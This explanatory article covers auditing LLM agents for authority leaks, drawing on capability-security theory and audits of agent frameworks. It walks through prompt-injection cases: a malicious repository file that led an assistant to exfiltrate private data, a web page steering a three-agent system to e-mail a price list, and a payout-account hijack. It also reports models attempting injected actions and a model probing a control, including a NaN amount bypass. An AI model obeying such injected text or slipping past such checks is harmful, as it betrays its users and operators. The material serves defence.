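# Auditing the tools and permissions of LLM agents for authority leaks

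## Agents, permissions and what an authority leak is

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. It can use functions called tools to read files, search the web, send e-mail or make payments, and it can pass parts of a job to other agents. Whoever sets up the system decides which tools each agent gets, usually with some idea of what the agents should and should not cause. An authority leak exists when somebody, often a person with no permissions at all, can use an agent to cause an effect that nobody meant to let them cause. Auditing for leaks means working out who can cause which effects, based on the agent's configuration and behaviour. The problem is older than language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from people who designed operating systems in the 1970s and 1980s.

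### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and ordinary code carries out any actions. The AI company Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between application and model. The application specifies which operations exist and what arguments they take, the model emits a structured request to use one, and the application's code (or sometimes Anthropic's servers) runs it. The result goes back into the conversation, and the model reads it before producing its next output. Software, often an off-the-shelf framework, repeats this loop until the model gives a final answer instead of another request.

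Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $f$ is the model, $p$ the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ the record of all earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ whatever memory the agent keeps between tasks. The action $a_t$ is a tool call with particular argument values, or a message to the user. Their running example is a cooking assistant. Its user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and an order for the ingredients, so the agent searches for recipes, asks the user to pick one, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. Some recipes may come from blogs. Once a blog's text is in the record, it influences every later action, including the one that spends money.

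An agent can also delegate part of the task to another agent, called a subagent. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a loop in which the model can hand off to another specialist, and the software then continues with that agent. In another common design, the original agent stays in charge, sends the subagent a written task and reads the reply much as it would read a tool result. In both designs, the subagent may have different tools from the agent that called it.

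Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to Shen, Toyoda and Leung's *MCP-38* (2026). In July 2026 its maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. A host application, such as a chat program or a code editor, runs a separate client for each server it connects to, and the servers offer the tools. A client sends `tools/list` and receives each tool's name, a free-text description and a schema for its arguments. To run a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the name and the argument values. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them by itself. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny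 any call.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host holds the conversation and enforces these boundaries. However, text returned by separate servers can still end up in the same model's context.

### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. Siu and colleagues object to definitions that count any instruction inside a document as an attack, since a request to delete a certain file may be routine in one setting and sabotage in another. Their definition requires both that the agent follows instructions from a source without the authority to give them and that the resulting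 action does not serve the user's task. This is more exact but harder to apply, because one has to know which input caused an action and where that input came from. The framework simply assumes ideal functions that provide this information.

Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers contributed malicious files to public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read such a file through an MCP tool, the file's contents led it to call a second tool, which sent out data from private repositories. The attackers had no access to those repositories and relied on the assistant's access instead.

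### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

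The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in that directory too. A user who had learned the name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler's license allowed it to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with rights from two sources, the user who had started it and the license, and could not indicate which it was using for which file. He called it a confused deputy. A deputy acts for more than one principal, meaning a person, organisation or program on whose behalf it holds and uses permissions. It becomes confused when someone who lacks a right gets the deputy to use one it holds. Ambient authority makes this possible. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro define it as authority that a program exercises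 without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request either succeeds or fails.

The obvious repairs do not work. If the compiler refused every file outside the user's own directory, it would block people with good reasons to write elsewhere. A ban on SYSX would lock out users with legitimate access to files there, and the compiler's code was written before the directory was given that name. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files open, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two sets of rights, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

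Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. Object-capability systems base all their access rules on this idea. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user with no right to overwrite the bills would have no capability for them. MCP mostly passes names. For example, a shopping server may return an identifier for a basket, which the model repeats in later calls. The MCP specification warns that for servers with authenticated callers such a handle "is a name, not a capability", so the server has to check on every call whether the caller may use that basket.

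Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, applies Hardy's diagnosis to agents. A support agent that reads customers' e-mail and can issue refunds is in roughly the compiler's position, because it holds the company's payment key and takes the amount and destination from text that a stranger may have written. A schema can reject a malformed account number but cannot determine whether the account should receive the money. Mellafe Zuvic therefore separates tool exposure, which is the choice of tools an agent is offered, from per-call authorization, which checks before a tool runs that the call is allowed with these argument values in this context. The frameworks he examined provide only tool exposure by default. If anything, the agent is worse placed than the compiler, because the text it reads can change which tool it calls next, whereas Tymshare's user could choose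 only a file name.

Security documents for MCP also use Hardy's term "confused deputy", but for something narrower. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a proxy server that connects many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. After the user has consented once, the browser keeps a cookie recording that consent. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends the user a link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access to the service as that user. This follows Hardy's pattern but doesn't involve a language model, so an auditor who checks only for this kind of confused deputy will miss every leak that runs through a model's context.

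### Least privilege, and why it falls short

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so it covers accidents as well as attacks. They also pointed out that it leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

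The home files license broke this rule because it let the compiler write to a whole directory when it needed to write to only one file. If Tymshare had granted it access only to that file, (SYSX)STAT, the bills would have been safe. But users could still have misused this permission, the only one the compiler needed, by naming (SYSX)STAT as the place for debugging output and wrecking the statistics. Hardy notes that this file needs protecting too.

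*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. A party's permissions are the actions it may take directly, such as reading a given file or calling a given tool. Its authority is every effect it can cause, directly or by influencing others that hold permissions. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a system's password file and Bob does not. Alice is also allowed to talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob now has authority to read the file without permission, and neither of them has broken a rule. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous.

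Bob's authority depends partly on permissions (Alice can read the file and talk to Bob) and partly on what Alice does. If she never forwards anything, he gets nothing. If Alice is a short program, someone can read her code to find out what she forwards, but if she is a language model, her behaviour depends on the text she has been reading, which is a large part of why agents are hard to audit. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later turned Miller's informal notions into formal definitions for a small programming language.

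### What counts as a leak

An authority leak is a chain of steps, each of which the system permits, that lets a party cause an effect that whoever granted the permissions did not intend to let it cause. The party may be a user, a subagent or the author of a document.

The words "did not mean" make the definition hard to apply, because a table of access rights does not record why someone withheld a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline whose boarding agents may print the passenger list for a flight. Its reservation agents may not, because the airline wants staff at the right level to review any police request for the list. Suppose boarding agents will read the list out to any colleague who phones. Reservation agents then have authority over a list they have no permission to print. Whether this is a leak depends on why the airline withheld the permission, so an auditor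 who finds the route in the table still has to ask the airline.

The definition requires neither an attacker nor any damage. Hardy says that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and that it "became wrong" when they added the license. From then on, anyone who could run the compiler could destroy the billing records, although for a while nobody did. The leak also doesn't depend on the motives of the user who finally did it, since someone who typed the file name by mistake would have destroyed the same Tymshare records.

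### Three agents and a web page

Suppose a company builds an assistant out of three agents. An orchestrator, O, takes requests from employees and may call `read_files` on the company's documents. A researcher, R, may call `fetch_web`. A mailer, M, may call `send_email`. O sends tasks to R and M and receives their replies. An audit graph, which shows who can call, inform or direct whom, has seven edges for this system:

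| Edge | Kind | What passes along it |
|---|---|---|
| O → `read_files` | permission | O opens company documents |
| R → `fetch_web` | permission | R retrieves pages from the open web |
| M → `send_email` | permission | M sends messages to any address |
| O → R | message | research tasks |
| R → O | message | findings |
| O → M | message | text to send, and the recipient |
| M → O | message | confirmations and errors |

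A reviewer who checks the permissions one at a time finds little to object to, because they seem to apply least privilege carefully. R can access the open web but has no files to disclose. M can write to anyone but has only the information O passes to it. O can read confidential documents but has no tool for sending them anywhere.

An employee asks the assistant to e-mail a summary of upcoming trade fairs. R fetches a page on which someone has written that the current price list must be sent to a certain address. R includes this instruction in its findings, and O treats it as part of the task. O opens the price list with `read_files` and gives M the contents and the address. M sends the message. The page's author appears nowhere in the company's configuration and holds none of the three permissions, yet has chosen both the file and its recipient. The route uses all three permission edges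 and every message edge except M → O. The company cannot simply remove O → M, because employees want the assistant to e-mail things to people.

None of this is certain. R might leave the sentence out of its findings, O might disregard it, and M might question the address. A static audit, which examines code, configuration and tool descriptions without running anything, can find the route. A dynamic audit, which involves observing the models as they run, is needed to find out whether these particular models will follow it. The author of the page need not be an attacker. Trade fairs ask exhibitors for price lists, and an organiser's honest request, on a page meant for companies that have already signed up, could lead to the same file being sent out by the same route.

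## How authority spreads through a graph of references

Whoever wrote the trade-fair page had no permissions but still chose a file and who would receive it. To find such routes in a larger system, an auditor needs exact rules for how a right, or the use of a right, passes from one party to another. These rules are unusually simple in object-capability systems.

### Four ways to get a reference

In these systems every component is an object, which means a piece of code together with some state, and the state consists of references to other objects. One object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. A message can carry further references, so the graph changes as the program runs. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, gives the objects human names and lists every way in which Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol:

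- **Initial conditions.** Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- **Parenthood.** Bob creates Carol, and at that moment nobody else has a reference to her.
- **Endowment.** Alice, who has a reference to Carol, creates Bob and builds the reference into him.
- **Introduction.** Alice has references to both Bob and Carol, and she sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol.

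Bob cannot guess Carol's memory address or find her in a global variable. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path joins two parts of the graph, nothing inside them can create one. A single object that bridges them controls everything that passes between them.

Most programming languages break these rules somewhere. In Java, objects can communicate through shared static variables without holding references to each other. Java also resolves the names of certain system classes for any code that mentions them, and some of those classes carry authority. Miller calls these "magic names", because whoever loads the code cannot withhold the authority that the names give it.

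Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands to show that a program needs less access when it receives references to open files instead of filenames. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two strings, so `cp` has to open the files itself and needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` the file descriptors. `cat` needs no other access to copy the data, although Unix gives it the user's full rights anyway. An LLM agent's `read_files` tool usually resembles `cp`, because the model supplies a path as text and the tool uses its own rights to open the file.

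### Passing on less than one holds

A reference gives full and permanent access to its object. If Alice wants to give Bob less access to Carol, she writes a small program that forwards only the requests she allows, and gives Bob a reference to that program instead. Passing on a narrower right than one holds is called attenuation.

The best-known example is the caretaker, which David Redell described in 1974. Alice creates two objects that share a variable called `enabled`. The first is a forwarder, which passes every message to Carol while `enabled` is true and raises an error otherwise. The second is a gate, which can set `enabled` to false. Alice gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the gate. If Bob passes the forwarder to Ted, Alice can cut off both at once. She could also have the forwarder let through read requests but not write requests.

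The caretaker fails if Carol replies with a reference to herself, because Bob then has direct access that the gate cannot block. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses it, in either direction, in a new caretaker under the same gate. Alice can then separate Bob and Carol even if both try to stay connected. In Miller's code, plain data such as numbers and text crosses the membrane unwrapped, since Alice cannot make Bob forget what he has learned.

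Once the gate closes, Bob can no longer reach Carol through the forwarder, although Miller and colleagues concede that nobody can take away his reference to it. Critics nevertheless held for decades that capability systems could not revoke access. Miller and colleagues quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in 2001 that "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The critics had looked only at permissions. By that measure Alice revoked nothing, because Bob never had permission to access Carol and still has permission to call the forwarder.

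Auditors can make the same mistake. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer investigating an incident should get a list of everyone with access to the compromised object. If the object is Carol, Bob won't be on the list. Miller and Shapiro point out that this failure can happen without an attacker or an accident, since Alice only followed good practice.

### The dispute over confinement

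Critics also doubted that capability systems could solve the confinement problem, which Butler Lampson posed in 1973: how to let an untrusted program work on private data without letting it pass the data on. The most influential argument came from W. E. Boebert in 1984. In his example, Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance. Alice may write to a memory segment called Low, which Bob may read but not write. Alice stores her capability for writing to Low in Low itself. Bob reads the capability and can then write secrets to Low, where Alice can read them.

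Miller and colleagues agree that this arrangement leaks. They reply that Boebert assumed a program can send a capability wherever it can send data, whereas nearly all capability systems have separate operations for the two. If Bob's right to read Low covers only data, he never gets Alice's capability. Boebert's result does hold for any system that does not distinguish the two kinds of transfer, such as Amoeba, an operating system whose capabilities are secret strings of bits that a program can copy like any other data.

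Miller and Shapiro show how to build a one-way channel out of ordinary objects. In their example, Cassie trusts neither of two programs, so she creates a writer and a reader that share one integer variable. She gives the writer to the first program and the reader to the second. Because the writer accepts only integers, the first program can send numbers to the second, but neither can pass the other a capability. To make sure the programs have no other connections, Cassie accepts only their code from the manufacturer and starts them herself, so that they begin with only the references she supplies. This doesn't work for a service that is already running on the manufacturer's website, because she can't tell what else it is connected to. A company that connects its agent to somebody else's MCP server has the same problem. Miller and Shapiro's analysis also excludes covert and side channels.

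Some security engineers remained unconvinced. On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter complained that Miller and colleagues answered objections by adding extensions to the capability model. Peter Gutmann thought that they had chosen their examples carefully and proposed solutions that might not work in practice. Leichter's complaint is weak for revocation, because a caretaker is an ordinary program that requires no change to the model. Gutmann's objection is harder to dismiss for LLM agents, because they mostly run on software without object capabilities.

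### The safety question

Before granting a right, its owner would like to know who might eventually get it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) expresses this question mathematically. Its model is a table with a row for every subject, such as a running program, and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell holds a set of rights. A command changes the table by checking whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carrying out a list of primitive operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might check that Sam owns a file and then enter `read` in Joe's cell for it.

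A command leaks a right $r$ if it enters $r$ in a cell that did not contain it. A starting table $Q_0$ is unsafe for $r$ if some sequence of commands leads to a leak:

$$Q_0 \text{ is unsafe for } r \iff \text{there are } Q, \alpha \text{ with } Q_0 \vdash^{*} Q \text{ and } \alpha \text{ leaks } r \text{ from } Q$$

Here $\vdash^{*}$ stands for zero or more commands. This sense of "leak" does not depend on intent, so every owner who can share a file makes the table unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing "reliable" subjects before the test, meaning those who could pass on the right but whom the owner trusts not to.

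They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system and every starting table. The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite list of moves. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to turn any Turing machine into a protection system:

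1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes a further right, which only the subject under the reading head has.
3. Each move becomes a command. Suppose the machine, in state $q$ and reading $X$, should write $Y$, go left and enter state $p$. The command checks for $q$ and $X$, deletes both, enters $Y$ in the same place and enters $p$ for the subject on the left.
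4. When the head passes the end of the used tape, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for safety could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Limiting the number of subjects and objects by removing the commands that create them makes the question decidable, but it is still complete for polynomial space, so answering it probably takes exponential time. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but these are "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof about how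 hard this restricted case is.

Miller argues that the theorem shows only how easily one can design rules that make it impossible to calculate who might get a right, though people often take it to mean that this is always impossible. With other rules, the calculation can be fast.

### Take and grant

The take-grant model has a fixed set of rules. It represents a system as a directed graph whose vertices are either active subjects or passive objects. An edge from $x$ to $y$ carries the rights that $x$ has over $y$. There are four rules:

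- **Take.** If subject $x$ has the right to take from $y$, and $y$ has right $\alpha$ over $z$, then $x$ can acquire $\alpha$ over $z$.
- **Grant.** If subject $x$ has the right to grant to $y$, and $x$ has right $\alpha$ over $z$, then $x$ can give $y$ right $\alpha$ over $z$.
- **Create.** A subject can create a new vertex and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A subject can give up rights it has.

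Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, found that the safety question for this model can be answered in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create new vertices without limit. The proofs in Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (1988) show why. Removing rights never helps anyone gain one, so the algorithm can ignore that rule. A new vertex connects to the old graph only through its creator and opens no route between parts that had none, so the algorithm has to examine only the starting graph. A vertex $x$ can gain right $\alpha$ over an existing vertex $y$ only if some vertex already has that right and a suitable chain of take and grant edges connects that vertex to $x$. Where the chain passes through passive objects, the edges have to point in certain directions.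 In Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's model, the designer can write commands that test and change several cells at once, which is enough to simulate a computer. The take-grant model has four fixed rules instead, so the linear-time result applies only to systems that those rules describe accurately.

Bishop also shows that when two subjects cooperate, rights can move between them in either direction, whichever way the edge points. Suppose $x$ has a right over $z$, and the only edge between $x$ and $y$ lets $x$ take from $y$. To pass the right to $y$, $y$ first creates a new vertex $v$ with take and grant rights over it. Then $x$ takes from $y$ the right to grant to $v$ and uses it to give $v$ the right over $z$. Finally, $y$ takes that right from $v$. Bishop calls a maximal group of subjects connected by take or grant edges an island. Every member of an island can obtain any right that another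 member has.

### Information that moves without rights

None of this accounts for someone who reads a confidential document aloud. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguish de jure transfer, in which a user acquires direct authority to read some information, from de facto transfer, in which the user gets the information itself, usually as a copy. They added four rules, each of which lets $x$ learn something from $z$ by way of $y$ without changing anybody's rights:

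| Rule | Existing rights | How the information moves |
|---|---|---|
| Post | $x$ can read $y$; $z$ can write to $y$ | $z$ leaves it in $y$, where $x$ reads it |
| Pass | $y$ can read $z$ and write to $x$ | $y$ copies it from $z$ to $x$ |
| Spy | $x$ can read $y$; $y$ can read $z$ | $y$ reads it from $z$, and $x$ reads it from $y$ |
| Find | $z$ can write to $y$; $y$ can write to $x$ | $z$ writes it to $y$, which writes it to $x$ |

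Only a subject vertex can act in a rule. Bishop assumes that all information that can move has moved. An algorithm can again decide in linear time whether $x$ could ever learn something from $z$, even when subjects use both sets of rules. Information can travel along more paths than rights can, and Bishop gives an example in which one party can learn a file's contents but can never obtain permission to read it.

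O, R and M have the same tools after the trade-fair attack as before it, and nobody took or granted any rights. A search for rights that change hands would therefore find the system safe. The rules for information would find a path from the web page to O, but they don't cover what O and M then did with the information, which caused the damage.

### The closure for three agents

A simple calculation covers this last step by assuming that whoever can send an agent a message might get it to use any of its tools. Let $P(X)$ be the set of tools that agent $X$ may call directly, and write $X \to Y$ if $X$ can send $Y$ a message. The calculation starts from the direct permissions and repeatedly adds whatever the recipients of each agent's messages have:

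$$A_0(X) = P(X), \qquad A_{k+1}(X) = A_k(X) \cup \bigcup_{X \to Y} A_k(Y)$$

It stops when a round adds nothing. The result is the closure of the permissions over the message edges. For the company's assistant, with edges from O to R and M and replies from both, it goes as follows:

| Agent | Direct permissions | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | `read_files` | all three tools | all three tools |
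| R | `fetch_web` | `fetch_web`, `read_files` | all three tools |
| M | `send_email` | `send_email`, `read_files` | all three tools |

A third round changes nothing. Although the company gave each agent only one tool, every agent might be able to cause all three to be used.

The leak depends on replies, so an auditor who draws only the calls that O makes will miss it. The graph will show a hierarchy in which O can reach all three tools while R and M can reach only one each. Miller and Shapiro avoid this by modelling a call and its return as two separate messages. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats every configured link between two agents as running both ways, because influence can return through replies, delegated files, tool outputs or injected instructions. It also considers one agent able to influence another if the first can write to a resource that the second reads,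 which is Bishop and Snyder's post rule applied to agents.

Tool results are also replies, so the web page's author, W, belongs in the graph, with no permissions and one edge to R. W gains `fetch_web` after one round, `read_files` after two, and `send_email` after three. This matches the attack, in which the text reached R, then O, then M.

An auditor can test a possible fix by deleting an edge and repeating the calculation. Deleting M → O makes no difference to W. Deleting O → M takes `send_email` away from W, but the other two tools are enough to send out the price list. O could include the list's contents in a research task, and R could request a web address that contains them. Deleting R → O confines W to `fetch_web`, but then O never receives the findings it asked for.

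The calculation takes little compute and is conservative, but it provides very little information about a system like this one. Whenever agents form a connected group in which every message can get a reply, each agent ends up with all the group's tools, like the subjects on one of Bishop's islands. Parisel therefore describes reachability as a measure of exposure and does not take a path as proof that anybody can command the agents along it.

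### Bounds that rely on behaviour

Miller's classification of bounds explains why the closure is so coarse. Let $EA$ be eventual authority, meaning everything that a party will in fact be able to cause. Nobody can compute it in general, because it depends on what every program does. The closure is a permission-based bound, or in Miller's terms a topology-based one, $TA$. It assumes that every component may do anything its permissions allow. A behaviour-based bound, $BA$, also uses what is known about the components that the auditor has reason to rely on. They are related by

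$$EA \subseteq BA \subseteq TA$$

An effect missing from either bound is therefore also missing from $EA$. Both bounds can raise false alarms, though $BA$ raises fewer. A list of current permissions is easy to check, but it can miss indirect access, as with Bob and Carol.

The caretaker shows why the tighter bound is useful. Based on permissions alone, the forwarder might give Bob its reference to Carol at any time, since Bob can talk to it. Anyone who reads its few lines of code can see that it never will, and people can prove this for small programs of this kind. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) begins with a wrapper that lets untrusted code read a stored value but not change it, so the owner can be sure that, for example, an even number stays even.

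The company could use the same idea in two places. It could put a short program between R and O that passes on only a date and a country code for each fair. The edge R → O would still be in the graph, so the permission-based bound would not change. The behaviour-based bound would be much smaller, because W could no longer send O a sentence about price lists. W could still supply false dates, which might lead O to do something unwelcome. Alternatively, the company could put a filter in front of `send_email` that accepts only addresses the employee has typed. W might still cause an e-mail to be sent, but not to a stranger. Both programs are short enough to read, and neither depends on how a language model interprets anything.

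Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies attenuation to chains of agents. An agent's effective authority is the intersection of the sets of rights held along its chain of delegation:

$$C_{\text{effective}} = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

For O and M, this gives $\{$`read_files`$\} \cap \{$`send_email`$\} = \varnothing$, so M could not send anything at O's request. To allow this, the company would have to give O the right to send e-mail too, which would make each agent's direct permissions look less minimal. The intersection limits a compromised M to actions that O and the employee may also take. But it does not stop the trade-fair attack if the employee and both agents are allowed to e-mail price lists. W's lack of rights has no effect, because W is not part of the chain. Tallam states that the architecture governs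 delegated action and not the behaviour of the model.

### When a component is a language model

Behaviour-based bounds depend on Miller's rule that an object reacts to a message only according to its code. This is literally true of a language model too, since its output is computed from its weights and input. But nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do with a particular web page, and no specification lists the requests it will refuse. Tests show only how it responded to the texts tested. An auditor who wants a guarantee therefore has to assume that the model may make any call its tools allow, so the permission-based bound applies to the model. The ordinary code around it can still justify a tighter bound.

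Language models also don't reliably separate data from requests. A message to an object has separate places for the name of the operation and for its arguments, so a forwarder can check the operation and treat the rest as data. In Cassie's one-way channel, an integer cannot turn into an instruction. An agent's model receives the user's task, tool results and replies from subagents as one sequence of text, and any sentence in it may influence the next tool call. Boebert's result also depended on mixing two things in one channel, but the parallel isn't exact because W's text does not give R or O any new permission. Conventional programs act on data too, but a programmer decides which data they act on and how.

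This also weakens some of the patterns. A membrane lets data through unwrapped, and O and R exchange only text, so a membrane between them would have nothing to wrap. File paths and e-mail addresses are also text, so a sentence from W can name any file that O can open, much as a user can name any file to `cp`.

Text can sometimes carry an access right itself. In the mailing-list discussion *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), Alan Karp gives the authorization tokens of OAuth, a common standard for access to web services, as an example of random strings that can serve as capabilities. If such a token appears in a model's context, the model can copy it into a message, and anyone who receives the message may be able to use the token unless the service makes further checks. Karp notes that caretakers are possible in any capability system, so a service can issue a token for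 a forwarder and switch the forwarder off later. Keeping the token in the tool's code is safer still, because the model can then cause the token to be used but never sees it.

The rule that only connectivity begets connectivity still holds, as long as ordinary software carries out the calls. A model can write a request for a tool it was never given, but the application will have nothing to run. If the closure contains no path from W to `send_email`, no wording on the web page can create one. This holds only if the graph is complete. Suppose the company deletes R → O, but R also has a tool for saving notes to a folder that O reads. W still has a route to all three tools, but a graph that omits the folder will not show it.

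## Where agent frameworks let authority through

A missing edge like the one through the notes folder can come from the software that runs the agents, because that software controls how a model's request becomes an action and what a subagent or a later session receives. The two main kinds are frameworks and harnesses. A framework, such as LangChain, is a library for building agents. A harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, is a finished program that wraps a model and carries out its tool calls. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that none of them runs on a general-purpose framework. Findings about frameworks therefore don't apply to these coding agents, which have their own permission systems and leak authority in different places.

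### From the model's output to the tool

Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit covers the frameworks LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, as well as the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He asked whether anything checks a tool call's actual argument values against a policy before the tool takes effect. The check had to be deterministic and fail closed, meaning it blocks the call whenever it cannot reach a decision. He assumed an attacker who can write text that the agent will read but cannot change the code, the tools or the policy.

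In LangChain's older design, a parser turns the model's output into an object with a tool name and an input. The dispatcher looks up the name in a table and calls `tool.run(tool_input)`. LangGraph's `ToolNode` works in much the same way. The shared tool code usually checks that the input has the right form and then runs the tool. It does not check whether the call is allowed, for example whether this amount may go to this account. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value does not block the call. They can also add a human approval step, which is not included by default.

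LlamaIndex looks up the tool by name and, if it exists, passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets a "not found" result and can try something else.

The Stripe toolkit has firmer outer limits. A developer lists the actions an agent may take, and Stripe's restricted keys permit only certain operations. Neither control checks individual transactions, and within those limits the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency, customer and redirect address the model supplies.

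All three stacks therefore provide tool exposure, but none authorizes the argument values of each call by default. Mellafe Zuvic describes this as a documented design choice that leaves the checking to whoever builds the agent, and he does not claim a vulnerability in any of the products. A company that has added its own check does not have the gap. He examined only particular versions of the public code and could not see what Stripe's remote server does. Three stacks are too few to generalize to other frameworks, but anyone can confirm the result by reading the dispatch code at the versions he lists.

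Even a carefully chosen list of tools could not close this gap. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and the second option discloses them to another organisation. The assistant may well need both tools, but whether it may use the hosted service for these records depends on the records. Permission to read them does not include permission to send them anywhere.

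### The payout demonstration and ScopeGate

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built two LangChain tools, `update_payout_account` and `issue_refund`, for a simulated merchant. He used a fixed output instead of a live model so that the demonstration would run the same way every time. The output contained a call to change the merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and LangChain's normal dispatch made the change. He then sent the identical call through ScopeGate, his own control, which blocked it because the only approved account was `acct_MERCHANT_001`. A companion demonstration gave the same result for LlamaIndex's default dispatch.

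A fixed output cannot show how often real models make such requests, so he cites his own tests of 27 models, in which the injected text presented the unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The test cases all came from one author, and the figures are for attempts inside a sandbox.

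ScopeGate sits between the model and the tools and uses no language model. It makes its decision in five stages:

1. **Scope.** It denies any tool that the policy does not list.
2. **Authorization.** For each argument that has a list of approved values, it denies a value that is not on the list.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount $a$ must be a finite number with $0 \le a \le c$, where $c$ is the ceiling.
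4. **Idempotency.** Some tools require a key that marks repeated requests as the same request, so that a looping agent does not pay twice. The key has to come from trusted context.
5. **Default deny.** It allows the call only if every earlier stage has passed. Any error counts as a denial.

The policy must come from the operator, and no part of it may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise the text that changed the account in the call could also add that account to the approved list.

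Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 ways of getting around ScopeGate. He changed capitalisation, inserted invisible characters, swapped letters for lookalikes, supplied the wrong types of data, altered tool names and entered odd amounts. The current version blocked all 48, but an earlier prototype had let through an amount of NaN ("not a number"), the special value computers use for the result of an undefined calculation. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that denies a payment when the amount exceeds the ceiling ($a > c$) lets NaN pass. The repaired rule requires the amount to be finite and within range, and NaN fails that test. The bug was in ScopeGate itself, not in any of the three stacks, and an auditor who only confirmed that a ceiling existed would have missed it.

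He also had another model, GLM-5.2, attack the control for 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized requests. The model also made nine malformed requests and two harmless ones that went through. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests. These samples are small, and a more capable or more patient attacker might do better.

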